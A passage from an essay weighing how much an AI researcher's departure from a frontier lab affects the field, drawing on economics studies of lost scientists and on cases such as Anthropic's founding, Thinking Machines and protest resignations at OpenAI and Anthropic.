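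Scientists who lost a co-author did become less productive. When both were of average quality, the drop was 12.5 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry. Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers for a similar estimate. The loss affected only people who had published with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years, whereas the American co-authors lost output even if the collaboration was long over. These figures are somewhat less certain because they come from a working paper, and the abstract of the published version, *Peer effects in science* (2011), mentions only the absence of effects within departments.

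The losses hurt students more than professors. *Quality matters* (2010), also by Waldinger, uses the dismissal of mathematics professors to measure how professors' quality affects their doctoral students. When the quality of a department's professors rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much departments typically differ, a student became 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. According to Times Higher Education, the students who suffered most had been working under highly cited supervisors. One version of *Peer Effects in Science* suggests that students were hurt more because they don't yet belong to any network outside their university, while professors can learn from colleagues elsewhere.

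*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how the dismissals and the Allied bombing of universities during the Second World War affected departments. A department that lost 10 per cent of its scientists fell behind by 0.2 standard deviations and was still behind decades later. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment set a department back by only 0.05 standard deviations, and it later caught up. The loss of star scientists did the most damage, because they attract other good scientists.

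This is consistent with the finding that colleagues carried on as before. A department of 20 that loses two people loses the papers they would have written, even if the other 18 work exactly as they did. It then has to fill the posts, and with its best people gone it may have to settle for weaker candidates for years.

Wars usually damage science in too many ways at once to isolate the effect of losing scientists. Ganguli and Waldinger's *War and Science in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 per cent fewer papers after Russia's invasion, but the war also damaged buildings or equipment at 22 per cent of the top universities and cut collaboration with Russian scientists by more than 40 per cent.

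### Ordinary inventors and ordinary workers

Most people who turn down a job at a lab are not stars, so studies of less famous people are closer to their situation. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) linked American tax records to patents to study the effects of inventors dying young. Eight years after a death, the inventor's former collaborators earned about 4 per cent less than similar inventors and had about 15 per cent fewer patents, weighted by citations.

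That is at least as large as the effect of losing a star life scientist, which is surprising if the harm comes from losing brilliant ideas. Jaravel and colleagues attribute it to how well people work together. The losses were concentrated in close-knit teams, and partnerships became more valuable the longer they lasted. When one partner dies, the other can find someone equally able but has to build a new working relationship. So Ruth might matter to a few close colleagues after several years at the lab, even if she never became well known, though she would matter much less in her first month.

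In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger and Heining (2022) studied about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers at small German firms. After a death, the remaining workers' wages rose on average, as did their chances of staying with the firm. This suggests that employers could not easily find substitutes outside the firm, since a death should not affect the other workers' pay if the firm can immediately hire someone just as good at the going rate. Substitutes were harder to find where few people in the local labour market had the relevant skills.

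When a worker died, colleagues in the same occupation gained, presumably because they could take over some of the work. When a manager or highly skilled specialist died, wages fell for people in other occupations, who seem to have been less useful to the firm without that person. If Ruth left an AI lab, another engineer who repairs large training runs might become more valuable, and a researcher who relies on her to keep experiments running might get less done.

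### When researchers arrive instead

The collapse of the Soviet Union let economists study the opposite change, an influx of scientists. Hundreds of Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after 1992. They were much stronger in some branches of mathematics than in others, so some American mathematicians faced a lot of new competition and others almost none. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared the two groups.

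American mathematicians whose work overlapped with that of the Soviet newcomers published less than before and became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. The Soviets' own papers roughly filled the gap, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total number of papers grew much. American universities had a limited number of mathematics posts and journals had limited space, so additional mathematicians largely displaced others.

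This is close to the case in which the number of posts is fixed and the field loses nothing when one person withdraws. It is evidence that this can happen even in highly skilled research. It is weaker evidence about frontier labs, whose budgets and staff have been growing quickly. An additional AI researcher can often find a lab willing to create a post, while a mathematician who fails to get one of a fixed number of university posts may leave research.

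### Discoveries that several people make

A person's absence also matters less if someone else was about to make the same discovery. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that once a culture has the knowledge an invention or discovery requires, someone will probably make it.

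In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton reported 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently, of which 179 involved two people and 51 involved three. He suspected that many more discoveries would have been duplicated if the first publication had not led other scientists to abandon the same work.

Merton thought great scientists still make a difference, because it takes many others to replace one. Other scientists also made at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries, but it took 30 people to do so. If Kelvin had been absent and only a few of those 30 had been working at the time, many of the discoveries would have come later.

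These lists can't show how common duplication is, because they leave out discoveries made by only one person. Derek de Solla Price (1963) tried to fill the gap with a model in *Little Science, Big Science*. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples have no takers, 368 have one, 184 have two, and 61 have three. The last two numbers are close to Merton's 179 and 51. Simonton (1979) later found that a similar chance model fitted a longer list of 579 multiple discoveries.

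If the model is right, most discoveries have only one discoverer, because 368 of the 632 apples that get picked are picked by only one man. The model also implies that if one man stayed at home, there would be about a 37 per cent chance that nobody else would pick the apple he would have picked, so someone else would get it in the other 63 per cent of cases.

The figure depends on the average number of people per apple, *n*. The chance that nobody else reaches for a particular apple is about e^(−n), where e is roughly 2.718. That chance is 5 per cent with three people per apple and 61 per cent with one person for every two apples. One person's absence should therefore matter least in the problems that the most people are working on.

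The model's fit to the lists is weak evidence, since other models could produce similar numbers. The people who compile the lists also have to decide when two discoveries are the same, and a loose standard creates more duplicates. Someone can pick an untouched apple the next year, so even the 37 per cent is mostly a risk of delay. The delay varies widely. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other botanists rediscovered them only around 1900.

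### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once one asks whose loss each study measured.

| Who lost or gained | What happened | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors | A star life scientist died suddenly | Output down 5 to 8% | *Superstar Extinction* |
| Co-authors | A German university dismissed an average scientist | Output down 12.5% in physics, 16.5% in chemistry | Waldinger, working paper |
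| Co-inventors | An inventor died young | Citation-weighted patents down 15% after eight years | Jaravel and colleagues |
| Other scientists in the department | The university dismissed colleagues | No detectable change | *Peer effects in science* |
| The department | It lost 10% of its scientists | Output down 0.2 standard deviations, still down decades later | Waldinger |
| The subfield, without the star's own papers | A star life scientist died | Output up about 5%, possibly no change | *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* |
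| American mathematics | Soviet mathematicians arrived | No clear growth in the total | Borjas and Doran |

Losing a scientist can do lasting damage to a university but hardly any to the subject. Suppose a university dismisses a physicist, who then finds a post abroad. Her closest co-author, in another city, may produce 10 per cent less because letters are a poor substitute for working together. Her old department loses all her work and may struggle to replace her. But physics still has her papers, and a younger physicist may get the post she left.

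A death differs because the field also loses the scientist's own future work, but newcomers can still make up for part of it. Newcomers in biology were well placed to do this because they could read almost everything the star had published and apply for public grants to work on the same questions. Recovery would probably be slower where outsiders can't see the work or afford to continue it.

### From universities to AI labs

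None of these studies covers AI researchers, so any figure for them is an extrapolation. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* warns against applying its results to fields organised differently, such as high-energy particle physics, where the equipment is so expensive that a few very large teams do the research. In this respect, frontier AI is far more like particle physics than medical research, which has many small laboratories.

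Large teams probably reduce the loss from any one departure. When the head of a small laboratory dies, there may be nobody left who understands the whole programme. A pretraining team usually has several people who know each part of the system, and they share code and records of past runs. Some knowledge is still held by only one person, and a growing lab where most staff arrived in the past year may be bad at writing things down. But short tenures also mean that fewer people have built the long partnerships that Jaravel and colleagues found so valuable.

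Shared compute reduces the loss further. If Ruth leaves, her colleagues can use her share of the chips for their own experiments the same day. Labs' reliance on compute also limits what we can learn from the German bombing. In German science, losing 10 per cent of the people did four times as much damage in the short run as losing 10 per cent of the buildings and equipment. With a labour share of 0.3, losing 10 per cent of its compute would hurt a frontier lab more than twice as much as losing 10 per cent of its researchers. The long-run comparison may apply better to labs, since a rich lab can buy more chips but may find it hard to attract good people after its leading researchers leave.

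Secrecy can increase or reduce the effect of losing a researcher. Outsiders can't take over a project they have never heard of, so a lab that loses the only person who understands an unpublished method may have to work it out again. But rival labs that keep their results to themselves are also more likely to be solving the same problems separately, like the several hands reaching for each apple in Price's analogy. Losing one researcher could then delay her own lab by weeks but barely change when the first lab succeeds.

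Most people who leave a lab also keep working, often for a competitor. Their departures are more like the German dismissals than the deaths, because the old employer and close collaborators can lose while the field keeps the person's work. The deaths are closer to what happens when someone gives up AI research altogether, though that person can still answer former colleagues' questions if their contract allows it.

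The American co-authors' losses became statistically clear only after three or four years, and the inventors' losses were measured after eight. A frontier lab may replace its models, methods and much of its staff in that time, so if the effect of losing a source of ideas takes as long to appear in AI, other changes may matter more by then. But the effect could also appear much sooner, because AI researchers test ideas in days or weeks rather than over a multi-year grant.

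Even if losing an ordinary researcher reduced her colleagues' output by as much as in these studies, the delay to the field would still be small. If ten people who worked closely with Ruth each became 5 per cent less productive, the field would lose the equivalent of half a researcher's work in addition to her own. If she is of average productivity, a year's absence would then delay the field by about 40 minutes instead of about 24. The loss would affect her team much more than the field as a whole.

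Meta's 2025 recruiting drive took people from some teams and not others, but it is a flawed natural experiment because Meta chose whom to approach and presumably preferred people from teams that were doing well. Those who accepted may also have been unhappy already. A lab could learn more from departures unrelated to the work, such as those caused by serious illness or a visa refusal, by comparing the affected teams' experiments with those of similar teams. It has the necessary records, but it would need enough such cases to distinguish a small effect from chance.

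The biology results also suggest that a leading researcher can affect what a field works on more than how much it produces. After a leading researcher died, the field's total output hardly changed, but the new papers drew on different ideas. A prominent AI researcher who favours one way of training models may likewise discourage colleagues from trying others. If she left, her lab might advance almost as fast towards a different kind of system, which could be safer or more dangerous than the one she would have built.

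## Where departing researchers go, and what goes with them

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab usually takes her ideas to another AI company. Experience with large training runs is worth millions to the few employers that can afford them and much less to anyone else, so the best offers tend to come from inside the field. Almost everyone whose departure made the news in 2026 joined a rival lab or founded a new one. Journalists exaggerate this pattern by reporting a famous scientist's move to a competitor and ignoring an engineer who leaves to teach. The estimated delays of two hours, or 24 minutes for an average researcher, apply only to someone who stops doing AI research.

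### What a move transfers

Much of what a lab knows is never written down. Its code records the settings that worked for a training run, but not necessarily the ones that failed or the warning signs an experienced engineer noticed before a run collapsed. Axios lists experience running enormous experiments among the things top researchers bring to a new employer. It adds that one or two important hires can lead to more, and that a major departure can set off others.

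The code, data and compute stay with the lab. Trade-secret law forbids departing staff from taking files, even in California. But California courts won't block a hire merely because the new employee will inevitably use what she remembers.

In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) tried to measure what employers gain from such knowledge. They used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace where some 16,000 American companies hired their AI workers from. They then tested whether companies produced more with the same labour and capital when they hired from firms that had invested heavily in AI. They did, and the gain was two to three times as large as the gain from equivalent hiring of other IT workers. An earlier study by Tambe and Hitt put the gain from hiring experienced IT workers at 20 to 30 per cent of the return that the workers' previous employers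 had earned on their own IT investment.

The benefit came from hiring people who had worked at companies that had few layers of management and experimented constantly. Hiring from other companies brought little benefit. A young AI lab is closer to the first kind of company than a bank is, but very few of the 16,000 companies can have been training frontier models, so the effect may be much larger or smaller at the labs.

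### How one lab's loss can speed up the field

Suppose the field consists of two labs with 1,000 researchers each, and one average researcher moves from the first to the second. With a labour share of 0.3, the first lab's output falls by 0.03 per cent and the second's rises by 0.03 per cent, so the total stays the same. Now suppose she knows that an approach the second lab is about to try has already failed at the first. If this saves the second lab 1 per cent of a year's research, the field gains about 0.5 per cent. That is more than 30 times the loss to the field if she had left AI and nobody had replaced her.

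The 1 per cent figure is invented, and few people know anything so useful, but the example shows that a move can easily matter more for the knowledge it spreads than for the labour it shifts. If the second lab is behind, the knowledge will mostly help it catch up, and may not bring forward the world's most capable model. But the first lab's lead would shrink, and that lab might feel less able to spend time on safety tests.

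A departure can also create a competitor. If the founders of a new lab raise money that would otherwise have gone to another industry, they add to the demand for researchers. Suppose the new lab wants 200 researchers at the current rate of pay. In the labour-market model used earlier, the field grows by 200 × e_S/(e_D + e_S). With e_D = 1, this is about 46 people when newcomers respond weakly to pay (e_S = 0.3) and 150 when they respond strongly (e_S = 3). Existing labs lose the rest, so a departure can enlarge the field even if it leaves the old employer with fewer researchers.

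### Anthropic, founded by people who left OpenAI

The best-known example is Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and a group of colleagues, several of whom had helped build the language model GPT-3. In May 2021 they announced the company, with $124 million in funding. They described it as a safety and research company that would try to make large models more reliable and easier to steer, and said it would focus on research at first.

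Anthropic's founders left OpenAI's code and computers behind but were soon training large models again. By December 2021 Anthropic had one with 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. OpenAI doesn't seem to have suffered much. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and stayed ahead of its rivals for some time. Anthropic released its own model, Claude, in the same month as GPT-4.

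People who think the split sped up the race point out that it turned one leading lab into two. Anthropic went on to raise billions of dollars from Amazon, Google and others, and some of that money would probably not have gone into frontier research otherwise. Anthropic also put pressure on the other labs. When Google's flagship model was delayed in the summer of 2026, investors worried that the company was falling behind Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*, a Reuters report on NDTV. Even Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic, counts its part in the race as a downside.

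In Anthropic's defence, it had a version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. The release of ChatGPT started one a few months later. Google had the researchers and money to compete with OpenAI whether or not Anthropic existed, and investors who wanted a stake in a frontier lab might have funded a different one.

The argument that the split improved safety rests partly on Anthropic's research, such as its work on what happens inside a model, and partly on its influence on other labs. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to how dangerous its models proved in tests. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The timing suggests that Anthropic influenced them, but the British government had also asked leading labs to publish safety policies before its November 2023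 summit. Labs can weaken these policies, so adopting one is only modest evidence that a lab will act more safely.

Nobody can know what the founders would have done if they had stayed. They might have made OpenAI more cautious, or lost the argument and had less influence than they have now. Their safety work might have gone ahead inside OpenAI, with more compute. Some founders also mattered much more to the outcome than others. Without Amodei there might have been no company, but if a junior member of the group had stayed behind, little would probably have changed.

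### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025. She hired Soumith Chintala from Meta and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, from Anthropic. In mid-2025 she reportedly turned down a $1 billion takeover offer from Meta. According to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026), Meta later hired five founding members of her staff, including Tulloch.

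In January 2026 OpenAI rehired three more: the Thinking Machines co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and the researcher Sam Schoenholz. At least two others were reported to be leaving the same week, one of them for OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, suggest that new labs struggle to keep people because they can't match the cash richer companies pay, their shares are riskier, and they may not be able to get enough chips. Thinking Machines had also said little about what it planned to sell. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else.

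The same person suggested that OpenAI saw a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising, since investors dislike founders leaving. If that was the aim, it had limited success. A 2025 funding round valued the company at $12 billion, and by September 2026 it was in talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. In November, Business Insider reported that the company was about to raise $5 billion at that valuation, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), but the deal had not closed and neither the company nor the lead investor would comment.

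The departures may still have hurt the company. Bloomberg reported talks at a $50 billion valuation in late 2025, before OpenAI's hires, so the company may have had to wait most of a year and accept a lower valuation. But the earlier talks may have failed for unrelated reasons.

Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the company who had been OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety, resigned in July 2026 because the workload had damaged her health. She too plans to stay in AI, and will look for a more predictable job. Dagens PS's *Hajpade startupen tappar medgrundare* cites a count that 13 of the company's 42 original employees had left.

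Thinking Machines nevertheless released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch, in the same month. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and the lab admitted that it was not the best model available (Constantin, 2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling*). In November, the lab unveiled Inkling 2 Small, which scored well above the lab's earlier models on an index that combines several tests (The Tribune, *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*).

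A lab can lose almost a third of its first employees in about a year and a half and still train a large model. It might have trained a better one, or trained it sooner, if those people had stayed. A shortage of compute could also explain why Inkling trailed the leaders, and outsiders can't tell how much the departures or compute contributed.

What the field lost is also unclear. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz returned to OpenAI's product side rather than its research division, so their move may have shifted some effort from research to product development. Zoph has since left OpenAI again, without a public explanation.

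### Google after Shazeer and Jumper

Google lost two famous researchers within days of each other in June 2026. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI to research how to build models (Chang, 2026, *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*). He had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most current language models. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, said he would join Anthropic after a rest.

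Many observers expected serious damage. Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer* quotes a technology entrepreneur who called Shazeer's departure "brutal news for Gemini", Google's family of models. Shazeer had been one of Gemini's three technical leaders. The other two, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left in August to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, two more of Google's best-known engineers. At the same time, Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day. Google had still not released a flagship Gemini model it had planned to launch in June.

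The departures probably didn't cause the delay, since a model due in June should have been nearly finished when Shazeer resigned in the middle of that month. Google had rehired him in 2024 to improve its reasoning models, which still hadn't caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's when he left, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. Google's difficulties may instead have encouraged people to leave.

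Google then released four models under the name Gemini 4. It restricted the most powerful, Argon, to a limited number of organisations. Carbon became generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), and Neon followed on 18 November, with Hydrogen as the free version. Google claims that Neon offers "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon beats Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on almost all benchmarks, presumably based on Google's own results. Companies choose which results to publish, so these results don't prove that Google had caught up. But five months after Shazeer left, and three months after the other leaders did, Google was still producing models it could plausibly compare with its rivals' best-known ones.

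This is weak evidence that the departures did no lasting harm. Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals probably helped to plan and train much of Gemini 4 before they left, so the models that Google begins without them would be a better test. In biology, the losses to co-authors became clear only after three or four years. A poor model in 2027 would still be hard to interpret, because so many leaders left together and Google's budget and management were changing too. No one can separate Shazeer's contribution to OpenAI's next models from the contributions of its thousands of other employees, either.

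The field as a whole may well have gained. Shazeer and Jumper are still working on AI or soon will be. Dean and his co-founders plan to automate machine-learning experiments first and other kinds of science later, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. They have worked together for between 14 and 30 years, so they take with them the kind of partnership whose loss hurt inventors so much. Google has invested in their company and will supply it with computing power, which suggests it expects to benefit from their work even after they leave.

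Shazeer had similarly left Google in 2021 because it would not release a chatbot he had built, and he co-founded Character.AI, which released one. His departure barely changed the number of people working on chatbots, but it helped bring the technology to the public sooner.

Unlike Shazeer's move, some moves bring a researcher back to frontier work and so add to the frontier labs' research staff. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, left his education start-up for Anthropic in May 2026. According to Financial Express, he was to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining Claude.

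### Do companies at the centre of these moves do better?

Three cases can't establish a pattern, and each involves unusually prominent people. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for a pattern in about 535 million employment records. The study searched job titles and descriptions for 213 terms related to AI, and counted a move whenever someone left such a job for a different company. It then mapped the moves between listed companies for each year from 2010 to 2022, separately for the United States, Europe and South-East Asia.

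They scored each company's position with PageRank, a method that Google developed to rank web pages. A company scores highly if it attracts people from other companies that score highly:

PR_i = (1 − α)/N + α Σ_j PR_j × (w_ji / s_j)

PR_i is company i's score, N is the number of companies and α is 0.85. In the sum over all other companies j, w_ji is the number of people who moved from j to i, and s_j is the total number who left j. If Alphabet has a score of 0.05 and a tenth of its leavers join a company, they add 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.00425, to that company's score. Half the leavers from a company with a score of 0.001 would add 0.000425, a tenth as much.

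AI workers' moves between companies became more concentrated from 2010 to 2022. Among companies that hired any AI workers from the others, the top tenth received about 56 per cent of those workers in 2010 and 73 per cent in 2022. But the leading companies often changed. In the United States, only 73 per cent of those in the top tenth by PageRank were still there a year later, compared with 90 per cent for other kinds of work.

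Network position predicted how investors valued a company. When a company's network score (on a logarithmic scale) rose by one standard deviation, its enterprise value (roughly the price of its shares and debts minus its cash) was about 2.3 per cent higher the following year. This accounts for the number of AI workers and other staff, assets, cash and any lasting differences between companies. The link with profits was weaker, at about 1.3 per cent, and could be due to chance.

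Li and colleagues also compared companies whose rank jumped with similar companies whose rank didn't. The first group became about 10 per cent more valuable on average, although the margin of error runs from less than 1 to about 21 per cent. Their revenue rose too. The two groups' values had followed similar paths before the jump, which makes it less likely that the first group was already doing better.

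Even so, this is only a correlation. Suppose a company wins a large contract for AI software. It hires experienced people from Alphabet to do the work, and its shares rise as investors learn about the contract. The company's network position would improve just before its value did, even if the new staff contributed nothing. Matching companies on their past doesn't solve this, because the contract is new. Li and colleagues acknowledge that changes in strategy or business prospects could affect both network position and value.

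To isolate the effect of hiring, researchers need to study moves that happen for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. Wang and colleagues try to approximate this by using differences in how strictly American states enforce noncompete agreements. That helps only if the rules affect companies' productivity only through hiring.

Li and colleagues' results also don't show whether hiring improves AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies, so they aren't in the data, and the ten most central American companies include Walmart and General Motors. The data end in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. A lab that loses Ruth can't conclude from these results that its next model will be worse.

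### Five places Ruth could go

Suppose Ruth takes the pretraining job and leaves after three years. The table uses the earlier assumptions of 5,000 researchers, a labour share of 0.3 and average productivity, and leaves out any knowledge she spreads. It also assumes that if she moved to a university, half of her work there would still help the labs.

| Where she goes | Effect of one year if she is hard to replace (net loss 0.77) | Effect if she is easy to replace (net loss 0.25) |
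|---|---|---|
| A rival lab or a start-up | No change | No change |
| A university | 9 minutes' delay | 8 minutes' gain |
| A government institute or another field | 24 minutes' delay | 8 minutes' delay |

If a researcher joins a rival lab, her old lab has one more post to fill and the rival has one fewer, so both may end up with about as many researchers as before. The main change is that the rival gains someone who knows how her old lab keeps its training runs going. Helping the rival catch up may be a good reason to go if it is the more careful lab, but if it is less careful, even a small contribution there could do more harm than the same work at her old lab.

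At a start-up, a departing researcher would probably have more influence over what the company builds. She might have fewer chips, although a company with no customers can use most of its chips for research. As an ordinary employee, she would have little effect on whether investors funded the company, and it would probably hire another engineer if she declined. Her choice would matter more if she founded the company or if the founders would give up without her.

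The university figures suggest that leaving a lab can speed up the field. If Ruth is easy to replace, hiring for her position restores three-quarters of a researcher's work. Her university work adds another half, so the total is one and a quarter, compared with one when she was at the lab. This assumes that she doesn't take a university post from someone who would have done similar work. The gain could be larger if she publishes methods that every lab can use, or trains students who later join the labs. She could avoid most of this speedup by studying something else, such as how to test whether a model is safe.

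At a government institute, Ruth could help officials judge labs' claims about their models. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. Ruth's contract would stop her from sharing her old lab's secrets, but she could still use her expertise to recognise a badly designed test. This knowledge is common at labs but much rarer in government, so she could affect how companies build AI more than the 24-minute figure suggests.

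Leaving for another field most clearly removes her labour from AI, but the effect still depends on whom she displaces. If a trading firm hires her instead of a physicist like Tom, he may look for work in AI. Her knowledge of training runs would go out of date, probably within a few years, but until then a lab could hire her back. Labs lose her labour only while she stays away, and people who leave frontier research sometimes return, as Karpathy did.

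## Resignations, safety roles and influence on what a lab does

A researcher who leaves can affect her old lab even if it replaces her immediately, because she may tell outsiders what she saw there. If she stays, she can object in meetings or refuse to approve a release. The economist Albert Hirschman named these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation that is getting worse, and voice means trying to change it by complaining, usually from inside.

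Hirschman thought that the possibility of exit strengthens voice, because managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave. A researcher who resigns can no longer threaten to leave. She also loses access to meetings and internal documents, so her knowledge of the lab goes out of date.

Trying to change what a lab does can matter more than withholding labour from it, even if the attempt is very unlikely to succeed. By the earlier estimate, an average researcher's year away from AI delays the field by about 24 minutes. A month has about 720 hours, so a 1 in 1,800 chance of persuading every lab to wait a month has the same expected effect. Nobody can estimate chances that small, but past resignations give some idea of what resigning in protest achieves.

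### Joseph Rotblat and the atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of the year he had learned that the Germans had given up the effort, and he went back to Britain. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

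Joseph Rotblat made no public protest when he left the Manhattan Project. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The project tested its first bomb about seven months later, and his departure had no visible effect on the schedule.

Rotblat's influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, which he helped found in 1957 and where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. His resignation gave his arguments moral weight, but scientists who had stayed until the end of the war campaigned for arms control too. A campaign that starts more than a decade after the resignation may also come too late for people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years.

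### OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). He also said he had given up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future.

At the time, OpenAI used financial incentives to make departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements. 80,000 Hours explains that people who signed could not criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Outsiders could learn the terms only from a leak or from someone who had refused to sign, as Kokotajlo had. In May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, and within about a week OpenAI was releasing former employees from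 the agreements.

This is the clearest case of a resignation that changed a lab's conduct, because each step led to the next. Piper's reporting and the public anger were necessary too, and a leak might eventually have had the same result. The change affected what former employees could say rather than how OpenAI trained its models. But it made later resignations more useful to outsiders, because those who left could criticise the company without risking their shares.

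The resignations from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, had a less encouraging result. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike urged OpenAI to put safety first, saying that it had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was short of compute, although OpenAI had promised it 20 per cent of the company's total.

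OpenAI closed the team the same week and moved its work into other groups. Losing both leaders probably contributed to that decision, though Leike did not want the team closed. Later that month, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee. The board may have been responding to the resignations, but the company had also just begun training a new model. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a rival lab, to do similar safety research.

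### Three resignations in early 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and warned that the world was in "peril", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). His public letter discussed several crises, including AI, and how hard people find it to act on their values. It did not ask Anthropic to do anything specific, so it is hard to say what would have counted as success. Later that month, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. There is no sign that his resignation made this more or less likely.

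Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, left that month, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in the New York Times that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising based on this information could manipulate them. She suggested alternatives, such as charging businesses more to subsidise free users, or giving an independent body binding power over how the company used the data. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements.

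Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She thought OpenAI had not deliberated enough about surveillance of Americans without court oversight, or about weapons that kill without human authorisation. OpenAI strengthened the agreement's wording on domestic surveillance, but it announced this several days before she resigned, so her resignation can't have caused the change. Earlier criticism may have, possibly including her own objections inside the company.

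### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026, drew far more attention. Coxon had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Ruth would also work on pretraining if she took the lab's offer. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but believed they had to win the race because no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

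The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. But he worried that pressure to move fast would lead teams to skip steps, and he urged researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he also suggested agreements between labs to limit their pace, or a temporary ban on some advances in capability.

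Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two senior Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then publicly supported him. Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Both were responding directly to Coxon, so his resignation prompted people inside the company to speak out. Their support also made it harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee.

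The effect on policy is less clear. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, but he had already been calling for regulation. Within a week, the heads of leading labs had called for a slowdown. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention that began after Coxon's post and grew with the executives' statements. The executives may have been responding to that attention, but they also had other reasons to speak, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real computer systems that summer. Both companies had paused some training before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't have caused those pauses.

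NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon told an audience at Stanford in November that he might have had more impact by staying and switching to safety research, and that he might go back to a lab. Ten days later he was outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. By then he thought there was too little time for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

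### Later departures, and refusing an offer out loud

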